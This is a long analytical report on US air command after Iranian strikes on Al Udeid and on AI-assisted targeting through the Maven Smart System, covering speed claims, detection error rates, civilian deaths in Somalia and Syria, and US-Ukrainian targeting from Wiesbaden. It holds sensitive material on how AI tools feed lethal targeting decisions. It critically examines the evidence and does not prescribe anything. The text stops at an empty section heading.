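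### Iran's attacks in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid. *Iran Severely Damaged US Air Ops Center in Qatar*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports 14 missiles, while The War Zone reports 10. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iranian officials had warned the United States beforehand, and air defences stopped all but one of the missiles.

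That missile hit a radome, the protective dome over an antenna. The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack Destroyed U.S. Satellite Communications Dish at Al Udeid Air Base* (2025) identified the antenna as part of a terminal that had linked the base to military communications satellites since January 2016, the first of its type outside the United States. The operations centre survived, but the base lost one of its main outside communications links.

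The war that began on 28 February 2026 was far more destructive. Several missiles struck the operations centre in the first weeks and left it unusable, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in June. Nobody was hurt, because the staff had already left. The military had expected an attack on Al Udeid and had directed the air campaign from Shaw from the first day. The magazine reported that losing the building did not interfere with the campaign. The war effort as a whole had reached more than 13,000 strikes by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

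The magazine relied on a senior official and other people it did not name, and it belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so its conclusion that nothing went wrong should be treated with some caution. Other sources support the main facts. David Deptula, a retired general who once directed the centre and now heads the same association's research institute, said on the record that the war "was run from the United States to a large degree". *Command overseeing Air Force operations in Middle East gets new boss* (Breaking Defense, 2026) repeated the report of a direct hit. An amateur analyst had posted a satellite image on 13 March that seemed to show two impact points on a large bunker at Al Udeid, though he did not identify the bunker as the operations centre.

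Shaw ran the air operations, under Central Command's headquarters at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, and other officials leading the campaign spoke to reporters there on 5 March, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still More Fighters, Bombers Set to Join Iran Air War*. A press briefing does not show who approved which target, or where. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations still described the Qatar centre as controlling all American air activity in the Middle East, which contradicts the magazine's account.

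On the first day of the war, an Iranian drone also struck the US Navy's regional headquarters, the Fifth Fleet base in Bahrain. By the next day, attacks had destroyed two radomes covering satellite terminals there, Business Today (2026) reported. At Al Udeid, they destroyed a tent surrounded by dishes. A Washington Post study of satellite imagery, carried in another article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), later found damage to a satellite communications site there. The Navy's top admiral has since said that the Navy won't use the Bahrain base in the near future, according to UA.News' *Pentagon assesses rebuilding US bases in the Middle East*.

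Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, sees these attacks as deliberate doctrine, or close to it. In *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026), she says Iran was systematically hitting the radars, communications, tankers and radar planes that American air operations need. By late March, Iran was launching over 90% fewer missiles and drones than at the start, by Central Command's count, but it concentrated those it still fired on such targets. The pattern supports her reading, though Joe Costa of the Atlantic Council said that stationary equipment on the ground is much easier to hit than planes in flight, a simpler explanation that may also be true.

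Central Command declined to comment on the damage to the operations centre. There is no public official record of how Shaw and MacDill divided the decisions, how staff rerouted messages after losing terminals in the Gulf, or whether the distance delayed or distorted any order. In October 2026 the Pentagon refused to support a visit to Al Udeid by Senator Chris Murphy, who sits on the committees for foreign relations and defence spending. Murphy called this part of a cover-up. Military Times' *Pentagon barred Qatar base access to hide Iran war damage* (2026) reports that a defence official cited a travel restriction from March and said the Pentagon applied it evenly. Some public knowledge of other bases comes from photos that serving troops sent anonymously to a broadcaster, as in CBS News' *New photos show widespread damage at U.S. positions* (2026).

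### How secure is South Carolina?

In 2019 Saltzman spoke of controlling forces from "secure locations back in the United States". Shaw is secure from the missiles that Iran fired at Qatar because it is far outside their range. Moving the staff probably saved lives, given what happened to the building they left.

Small drones launched nearby don't need that range. The War Zone reported that in March 2026 waves of unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where American heavy bombers are based. The drones attacked nothing. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had issued new guidance on protecting buildings inside the United States from small drones.

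The bigger weakness is that staff in South Carolina can't help aircraft if they lose contact with them. They depend on satellites, ground terminals and cables, and an enemy can jam, cut or bomb these links without attacking Shaw itself. The 2026 campaign suggests that the network had enough spare routes to survive the loss of several terminals. But Iran is much weaker in space and cyberspace than China or Russia, so the campaign is weak evidence of how the network would perform in a war with either of them.

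Cloud software introduces another risk. Torson described a plan to put all the Air Force's operations centres on one shared system, with each user seeing only what his role allows. If one building burns down, its staff can log in somewhere else. But a software fault, or an intruder with the right permissions, could affect several centres at once. Torson said developers had made over 100 changes to the working system within two or three weeks of one upgrade, and argued that frequent small changes are safer than rare large ones. This is standard practice in the software industry, and he may be right, but a faulty change could do serious harm during an air war.

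Corrupted data is harder to notice than a cut communications line, because the screens keep working. One wrong entry can reach every centre that uses the data, as with the shared target database. Access controls limit who can change an entry, but they can't detect a mistake by an authorised officer.

The Air Force also depends on a single regional centre again, unless it has another that it hasn't disclosed. It built up Shaw so that it would not depend on Qatar alone, but the Qatar building is now wrecked.

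### Smaller and more scattered command posts

Critics in the Air Force had wanted to break up the large centres well before the war. At an industry symposium covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the retired colonel Richard Reynolds called them "too large and unwieldy" and vulnerable to missiles and cyber attack. The alternatives discussed were mobile or airborne command posts, with commanders stating their overall intent and leaving tactical decisions to lower ranks. Coleman compared the existing centres to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

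Docauer suggested tasking orders that cover several days, along with standing instructions, so that squadrons could keep flying if the day's order never arrived. This would help with short interruptions, but Coleman's failed experiment in Afghanistan shows the difficulty with giving local commanders more control. They can operate independently while they have enough resources, but when two of them need the same tanker, someone with a view of the whole region has to choose between them. He concluded that units should decide things like where to park their jets, while the centre continues to allocate aircraft.

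Mobile posts are also vulnerable when they stop moving. On 27 March 2026, an Iranian attack on a Saudi air base damaged an E-3 Sentry on the ground. The E-3 is a radar plane that directs other aircraft from the air. Bases farther west are also within range. A missile attack in July killed three Americans in Jordan, according to Al Majalla's *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf?* (2026).

Deptula wants any new forward centre to be dispersed, hardened and better networked, and says critical sites should go underground. He told The War Zone that he had argued for hardening when Al Udeid was being built and that "it's all about money". In March 2026 the air command began looking for firms to design an underground "Combat Center Building" at Al Udeid. It expects to award a contract in January 2028, and has not said whether the building would replace the old centre.

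The Pentagon is considering a smaller presence in the Gulf, and Cooper supports discussing a move westward, according to an August report in The Jerusalem Post. But in late October the US military was approaching contractors about a secure campus with headquarters and operations buildings at a Qatari air base, according to MEED's *US military approaches contractors for Qatar airbase project* (2026).

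## The Maven Smart System, from drone video to strike planning

The move to South Carolina relocated the air planners, but people still did most of the planning. The Maven Smart System (MSS) changes the planning process by putting intelligence, possible targets and available weapons on one map. A staff can use the system near the front or on another continent.

MSS is one product of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme set up in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. The programme also develops image-recognition software, and MSS displays the results, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The distinction matters because most of the evidence on civilian harm comes from 2017 to 2019, when the military was already using the image-recognition software but MSS was at most a prototype.

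### From a white dot to 100,000 users

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to screen the footage first. The journalist Katrina Manson tells the story in her book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the model detected a particular object. This persuaded Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it working in the field by the end of the year.

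Google supplied some of the early algorithms. In 2018 its employees found out and protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, although most accounts say that Google left in 2018. Another company then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

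At first, soldiers saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working on a dedicated platform with several organisations, including the data-integration company Palantir and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Palantir's prototype became MSS. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, started testing it for targeting in 2020.

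On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own budget line. The change was due by 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. For the 2027 budget year the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system.

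MSS reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir claims that the user base doubles every six months, which fits these figures fairly well: 20,000 users in May 2025 would grow to about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has its own version.

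The totals presumably include many people who never work on a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that MSS was also being used for logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

### One target through the software

Suppose staff using MSS are looking for the truck that men were loading with rockets behind a bakery. Most public knowledge of what they would see on their screens comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, which tend to show the system working well.

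The staff first need their information in one place. In 2024 Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources, by Manson's count, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Many of the source systems used their own data formats. Before MSS, analysts went from one system to the next, sometimes collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. This is his own estimate, and he founded the project, but other officials also describe a lot of copying by hand.

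The shared map now shows the drone's video of the yard beside a phone call intercepted nearby. This helps an analyst see a connection, but the analyst can also see one that doesn't exist if the call's location is slightly off and it really came from the next street.

Computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, then scans the video and draws a yellow box around any object it recognises. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware. The truck gets a yellow box, and the baker's delivery van might too, because the software recognises vehicles but can't detect what is inside them.

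An analyst accepts or rejects the detection. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward, which is true if the analyst only has to confirm that the object is a truck. Deciding that the truck carries rockets, and that attacking it would be lawful, takes much more judgment. An officer who approves both equally fast has checked only that the object is a truck. One officer told Manson that he approved the algorithm's results in rapid succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept."

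Next, the software's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the truck, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. If a rocket battery could hit the truck in three minutes, a drone in six and a fighter in nine, a list sorted by time would put the battery first, even if its warhead would also destroy the bakery. The three criteria CSIS gives as examples all concern the attacker's side, so someone still has to compare what each weapon would do to the people nearby.

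The user then sends the strike request to the people with authority to approve it, and the order goes to the unit that fires. Stanley said in March 2026 that this used to involve "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. An error in retyping a coordinate could send a strike to the wrong building, so a single system should prevent some mistakes as well as save time.

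After the strike, staff follow the results on the same sensor feeds and can store the damage assessment in MSS.

MSS is a decision-support system as long as a person approves each strike. But General Chris Donahue, who expanded its use as commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and told her that "all this stuff will become automated".

### What language models add

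MSS later gained large language models through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes three tools that let users analyse files they upload, set up assistants with access to their organisation's information, and build their own functions without writing code.

The most obvious use is asking questions in plain language. An officer could type "Which vehicles have stopped behind this bakery at night in the past three weeks?" and get an answer without searching the video. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. He said they also help analysts work out what an enemy intends and draft courses of action.

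Palantir showed something like this in a 2023 demonstration of planned features. An analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed courses of action and used the same window to move parts of the plan forward. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described an assistant that took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Neither example shows how often officers use such advice in operations, or how good the advice is.

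Errors in these answers can be harder to catch than a misplaced yellow box, which an analyst can check by looking at the picture. If the assistant reports that trucks visit the yard every third night, the analyst has to reopen dozens of detections to check it, and some of those may be wrong. Analysts ask the assistant such questions to avoid this work.

Before American staff can show intelligence to an ally, they have to check what the rules allow, which is notoriously slow. MSS includes a library of disclosure policy that staff can search with help from a language model. This may be one of the more useful tools in the system, though a less dramatic one, because it could shorten some of the paperwork for allied officers working with a distant operations centre.

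The language model behind these tools was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to work on such networks. According to news reports, Claude was used in the 2026 war on Iran, through MSS, and in the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, through an unspecified Palantir system. During a contract dispute that year, the Pentagon told its suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

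Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude was an add-on and did not recommend targets. The parts of Maven that merge data and assess damage predate large language models, so the system can work without one. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Defense One reports that Claude helped coordinate the other parts and gave the operator a simpler way to use them.

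This corrects the idea that a chatbot chose whom to bomb. But an assistant that summarises detections or drafts courses of action also narrows what the officer sees, so it can influence the choice of target without recommending one.

### Speed: what the Scarlet Dragon exercises measured

The 18th Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop MSS for targeting. Soldiers and software developers practised the whole process together, from finding a possible target and checking that it was lawful to assigning a unit to fire. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so they quickly found features that didn't work.

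The best-known claim about MSS comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco writes that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. Later accounts often repeat this as a measured result. CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

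Probasco's study covers how the Army managed to build the software with at least 21 companies, and she put the details of MSS and its use outside its scope. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, all unnamed, between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. In her comparison with 2003, she doesn't define "performance" or give the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell.

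The corps may well have better figures, since its commander at the time, General Erik Kurilla, judged progress by targeting efficiency. But many of the interviewees had built or used the system, so they had reasons to think well of it.

An exercise also leaves out some of the work that staff must do in a war. Practice targets have no civilians around them, and nobody has to investigate afterwards whether the right people were killed. The figure of 20 counts only the people in the cell, who relied on satellites, software and developers outside it. It isn't clear whether the figure of 2,000 covers only people doing comparable jobs.

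Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Some later accounts imply that the system already does this. If a cell of 20 had to meet that goal, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's work (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000), not counting earlier preparation.

In March 2026 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a Palantir conference that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. People would still have to read the recommendations, and keeping up with that rate would require many more readers or much less careful reading.

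An unnamed NGA official gave Manson the largest figures, saying that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Together, these would make it fifty times faster, but nobody has said publicly which part of the targeting cycle got faster or what the official compared it with.

| Claim about speed | Who makes it | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
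| About 20 people match a cell of over 2,000 | Probasco | Unnamed interviewees and one observed exercise, with no figures for output |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, in Probasco | A goal for the future |
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | The NGA's director, in Tom's Hardware | A named official's remark at a Palantir event |
| Ten times faster, then another five | An unnamed NGA official, in CSIS | Manson's interview |
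| One system replaces eight or nine | Stanley, in CSIS | A named official's description |
| A live, shared view of the battlefield | Palantir, in CSIS | The company's unpublished documents |

Stanley's description is the most believable of these because it explains where the time was saved. His numbers are imprecise, though. By September he was speaking of "six, eight, ten" replaced systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Still, combining so many tools into one very likely saved staff a lot of time.

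The public evidence therefore supports the claim that MSS speeds up decisions, though the size of the gain is unknown. CSIS also suggests that the gain comes without loss of rigour, but it cites no test of rigour. To test this, someone would have to give the same set of targets, including some false ones, to teams with and without the software and compare their mistakes as well as their times.

### Accuracy: how often the detections were wrong

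Maven's first users in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

Manson also reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Such figures are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean the share of detections that are correct or the share of objects that are found. If 100 vehicles drive along a road and the software draws 60 boxes, 24 of them around vehicles, then 40% of the boxes are correct but the software has found only 24% of the vehicles.

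A person can reject a false box, though this takes some time and attention. If the software fails to draw a box around a child, nobody will notice the child unless someone is also watching the plain video.

The models have improved since then, so an error rate from 2017 is a poor guide to the software of 2026. But their performance can still drop when conditions change. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises told Probasco's team that an algorithm had performed worse as the weather shifted, and that they had worked with the developers to correct it. The exercises were useful for catching this, but in a war a staff might discover such a problem only after acting on the results.

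Some of Maven's builders believe better detection saves civilians. One of them wrote that the ten people killed in the 2021 Kabul strike would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed Maven. No Maven software was involved in that strike. An algorithm might have detected the child the strike cell missed, but software that labels people and cars would not have shown that the driver was an aid worker.

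The Pentagon has published no current error rates for Maven's models. Outsiders would have trouble getting them, since the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

### Civilian harm: Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the military brought Maven to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. The people using the software were in the same country as the strikes, so for them at least, early Maven involved automation without much distance.

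*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, compares Airwars' records from before and after this date. The figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), cover two years on each side. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
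| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60.

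Maven could have contributed to both. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and a force that finds more targets may well attack more of them. Software that lowered the risk of each strike could therefore still raise the total number of deaths.

But the rules for strikes changed in the same year. President Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. American strikes had already begun to surge in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived.

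Looser rules alone could explain the increase in strikes and in deaths per strike. The earlier period is also a poor baseline because its last months already fell under the new rules. The operators at first disconnected Maven, so it can't have influenced every strike in the later period.

The difference in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. About nine of 64 strikes were harmful (one in seven), compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four or five.

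The death counts are disputed too. In 2020 Airwars estimated that American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' later summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, raised the estimate to between 91 and 167, by which time the military's figure had reached five. Airwars includes a death in that estimate if the military has confirmed it, or if at least two credible sources report it and American forces were probably or certainly active nearby.

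The new study's two minimums total 104, more than the 91 Airwars had given for the whole campaign. Airwars may have found new cases or upgraded old ones. Or the study may include deaths with weaker evidence, in which case the standard of evidence could affect the comparison.

On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike hit a pickup truck and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a task force had watched live video of everyone who got into the truck and logged their movements, but mistook the woman and child for an adult man. The military's investigators found that some of the team were inexperienced but that the strike had followed standard procedures. The deaths count towards the total after Maven's arrival, but the errors the article describes were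 made by people.

The study acknowledges that other factors contributed and that proving AI's role across many strikes is nearly impossible, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used it. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), makes the narrower claim that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This seems right for Somalia, where the figures can't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths but don't support the promise that it would protect civilians. Asked about the study, Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny's summary of the exchange mentions no supporting data from the company.

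### The strike at Barisha

One strike in Syria gives more direct evidence of how Maven can affect who gets attacked. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends from a day's work at an olive press.

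Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat. Helicopters fired on it, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

If this account is right, the software worked as intended. It detected a real vehicle close to a raid in which American soldiers were at risk, and a more accurate detector would have found the same vehicle. If the vehicle had carried Islamic State fighters, people would tell the story as a success for Maven. After the detection, the commander had to judge very quickly who was inside.

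The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Outsiders still can't check what the commander saw on screen, whether anyone told him the alert came from software, or how long he had before he gave the order.

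## Ukraine and the allied command post in Wiesbaden

The 18th Airborne Corps, the American headquarters that had tested the Maven Smart System for targeting, deployed to Germany in early 2022. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, the corps was helping to plan strikes, although its own soldiers were not allowed to enter the war. The United States had pulled its military officers out of Ukraine before the invasion because it feared that a clash with the Russians could lead to a world war. Only a small group of CIA officers stayed, in the far west of the country.

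The journalist Adam Entous described the arrangement in a New York Times investigation of March 2025, and discussed much of it again in Michele McAloon's interview *The Secret History of the War in Ukraine with Adam Entous*. Within two weeks of the investigation, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, confirmed that the command centre existed and called it a "secret weapon", according to Meduza's *Former top Ukrainian commander Valerii Zaluzhnyi confirms existence of joint U.S.-Ukrainian command* (2025). The Americans had kept quiet about how closely they were involved in the strikes, but they had never hidden the building. A photograph in Olson's *XVIII Airborne Corps in Europe* (2022) shows the corps staff lined up outside it in Wiesbaden, near Frankfurt.

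### Who sat there and what they sent

General Chris Donahue, who had just taken command of the corps, set up the headquarters in an auditorium. He had worked in a similar way in Syria, where American special forces gave local fighters intelligence and advice from inside the country. Because the Wiesbaden headquarters was outside Ukraine, he needed Ukrainians to work there with him. Lieutenant General Mykhailo Zabrodskyi, who had studied in the United States, came first, followed by teams of Ukrainian officers with different specialties. They lived in a trailer camp with Americans, Britons, Poles and others.

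The Ukrainians and Americans had little trust in each other at first. Mark Milley, the top American officer, told Zaluzhnyi to dig trenches based on a satellite image, and Zaluzhnyi resented this because Milley's own people had left Ukraine. But Milley had far more intelligence on his screen than Zaluzhnyi had in Ukraine, and Zaluzhnyi had no direct access to it.

The two sides met at least once a day to compare what they knew. The Americans described what their satellites and other sensors showed, and the Ukrainians added reports from people behind Russian lines. They then agreed what mattered most that day, perhaps command posts or radars. American intelligence officers looked for specific examples, sometimes among things they had already found, and sent the locations to the Ukrainians. The Ukrainians loaded these onto their own digital map and decided how to use their limited guns and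 shells.

The US Army or NATO would internally have called such a location a target, but the Americans chose "points of interest" because it sounded less provocative. Entous writes that the term also had a practical reason, because Russian units moved and a location from Wiesbaden could be out of date by the time a gun was ready. Someone closer had to confirm it, so a point of interest was, at least in principle, a place worth checking.

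Some of the locations came through Maven. Saul David, reviewing Katrina Manson's book on the project, writes that the Ukrainians used Maven with their American rockets to hit ammunition stores, fuel depots and command posts. About a year later, an upgraded version also helped them find dynamic targets, such as mobile missile launchers.

### One strike, from detection to launch

The first test came in spring 2022, after the United States had supplied M777 howitzers. The Russians had a radar, the Zoopark, that tracks a shell in flight and calculates the position of the gun that fired it. Until the Ukrainians destroyed it, firing the new howitzers was likely to get them hit.

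The radar was hard to find while it was switched off, so Ukrainian troops fired towards the Russian lines to get the Russians to turn it on. American sensors then located it from its emissions, and the coordinates went to a Ukrainian gun crew in the east. On the phone, Donahue asked a Ukrainian commander something like "are you good?", and the commander said he was. The howitzer fired, American satellites showed that the shell had hit the radar, and the Americans passed this on. The Ukrainians could then move their guns forward in that area.

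Entous doesn't say how long this took or whether software helped. The radar was an unusually easy target for a distant headquarters because it revealed its own position, could hardly be mistaken for a civilian object and stayed in place long enough to be hit. A little later, the Americans watched a Russian force bring up pontoon bridges to cross a river. They sent several points at once while the force was stuck at the bank, and that strike also succeeded.

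### What "decision" means with two states

The Ukrainian crew fired at the Zoopark, but the two sides had agreed on the kind of target and the Americans had found this one. The Ukrainians could also start the process themselves when using HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher whose satellite-guided rockets reach about 84 km. Ukrinform's *Before Ukraine fires HIMARS, Pentagon confirms targets*, summarising a Washington Post report of February 2023, describes Ukrainian troops choosing a target and sending it to their senior commanders, who forwarded it to American officers at a base in Europe. The Americans checked the coordinates, and the Ukrainians fired only if they received confirmed ones.

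A Ukrainian official quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *WP* (2023) said the check was meant to persuade Washington to keep supplying long-range weapons. It also helped save scarce rockets.

The Pentagon's spokesman, responding to the Post, said that "the U.S. does not approve targets" and that it took no part in selecting or engaging them. The first claim is true if approval means a formal order. But if the Ukrainians fire no rockets without American coordinates, the Americans can stop a strike by withholding them, which has much the same effect as refusing approval. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the daily meetings.

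The soldiers who fire the weapons may have the least say in the decision. "We get some target coordinates, we drive out to a designated launch site," a soldier on the M270, a tracked launcher, told Kyiv Post. His crew fires, packs up and leaves. The Ukrainian commander above them can refuse to strike, and some commanders used that power more than others. Yurii Sodol, a marine general, acted on target locations from the Americans with little hesitation. Oleksandr Tarnavskyi, who commanded in the south during the 2023 counteroffensive, wanted his own drones to verify them first. Entous says this slowed everything down and reduced Ukraine's advantage in speed. It may also have caught mistakes, but without knowing how many of the locations were wrong, nobody can judge whether the checks were worth the delay. In any case, those who plan or decide on an attack have a legal duty to verify the target.

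A related legal question is when a state that helps another fight becomes a party to the war. *At war? Party status and the war in Ukraine* proposes that the state's contribution must be directly connected to harm done to the enemy, and coordinated closely enough to involve the state in decisions about operations. Providing coordinates for a particular shot seems to fit the first condition well. Whether the meetings in Wiesbaden fit the second depends on how much say the Americans had, and calling the result a "point of interest" does not settle that.

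The Americans had less say over the larger plans than they thought. In January 2023 the two sides held war games and agreed on one main thrust south towards Melitopol, with a smaller operation in the east to distract the Russians. President Volodymyr Zelensky then approved a different plan in Kyiv, which added a major offensive in the east and split the ammunition in half. Zabrodskyi had assured Milley in good faith that the plan would not change. The Americans had a trusted partner in Wiesbaden, but they knew little about the arguments in Kyiv's headquarters because nobody from the US military was there.

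### When the supplier withdraws

In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly cut off intelligence to Ukraine. Kyiv Post, in *Trump Cuts Ukraine Off US Military Intel*, expected little damage to Ukraine's knowledge of the Russian army in front of it, since Ukraine had thousands of drones, agents and prisoners of its own. Strikes on hidden headquarters far behind the front were likely to suffer more. ATACMS, an American missile with a range of up to 300 km, also relied on encrypted satellite navigation that the order blocked. Two people familiar with the targeting told the newspaper that the United States had never given Ukraine live satellite feeds, so Americans had always chosen what to pass on.

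Later that year Washington gave more help with strikes inside Russia. American data for attacks on oil refineries covered the drones' routes, altitude and timing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lrytas' *NATO pareigūnas* (2025). By October 2026 the same administration wanted those attacks stopped. According to UA.News' *The Great Political Game* (2026), Ukrainian officials said the administration had threatened to end intelligence sharing, while an American representative denied any direct threat. Ukraine's foreign minister said intelligence sharing was continuing.

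In January 2026, President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France now supplied two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, according to VietNamNet's *Quốc gia thay Mỹ cung cấp phần lớn tin tình báo*. He did not specify what the two thirds measured. A large volume of reports might not include the one satellite detection that a strike depends on. Gökmen's *Pentagon preparing to hand NATO command coordinating Ukraine aid to ally* (2026) quoted a Ukrainian official as saying that no one could replace American satellite reconnaissance and target designation. The official was otherwise fairly relaxed about the plan to hand the Wiesbaden command's successor to another NATO member within about a year.

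### Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Ukrainian forces can carry out most strikes without a headquarters in Germany. A drone crew spots a target, and a gun or another drone a few kilometres away attacks it. Ukrainian volunteers and programmers began writing software for such strikes after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Three programs have become well known.

| Program | What it shows | Who enters the data | Who acts on it |
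|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | A shared map of enemy and friendly forces, with live video | Drone crews, observers, intelligence staff | Commanders at every level and drone units |
| Kropyva | A map on a tablet, with aiming calculations for artillery | Observers and gun crews | Gun and mortar crews, small units |
| GIS Arta | Reported targets and the guns that could reach them | Observers and drone crews | Artillery commanders and gun crews |

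Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a Russian howitzer under trees. The crew marks the howitzer on Delta's map, where the duty officer at a command post sees it next to the video. He checks that no Ukrainian unit is there and picks a weapon. If he picks a gun, GIS Arta can show which guns are in range and free, and Kropyva gives the gunners the direction and elevation. If he picks an attack drone, its pilot gets the location and can watch the same video while flying the drone there. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead to film the result. This is only one possible route, because the programs overlap and units combine them in different ways.

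Delta is the largest of these systems. In *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that troops add over 8 million objects to the map each month and that the system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. An AI platform called Avengers automatically detects equipment in the video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline*. That is at most about 52,000 a month, or under 1% of the number of objects added. The two figures may count different things, but they suggest that people still add most of the objects.

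### Claimed times and counted hits

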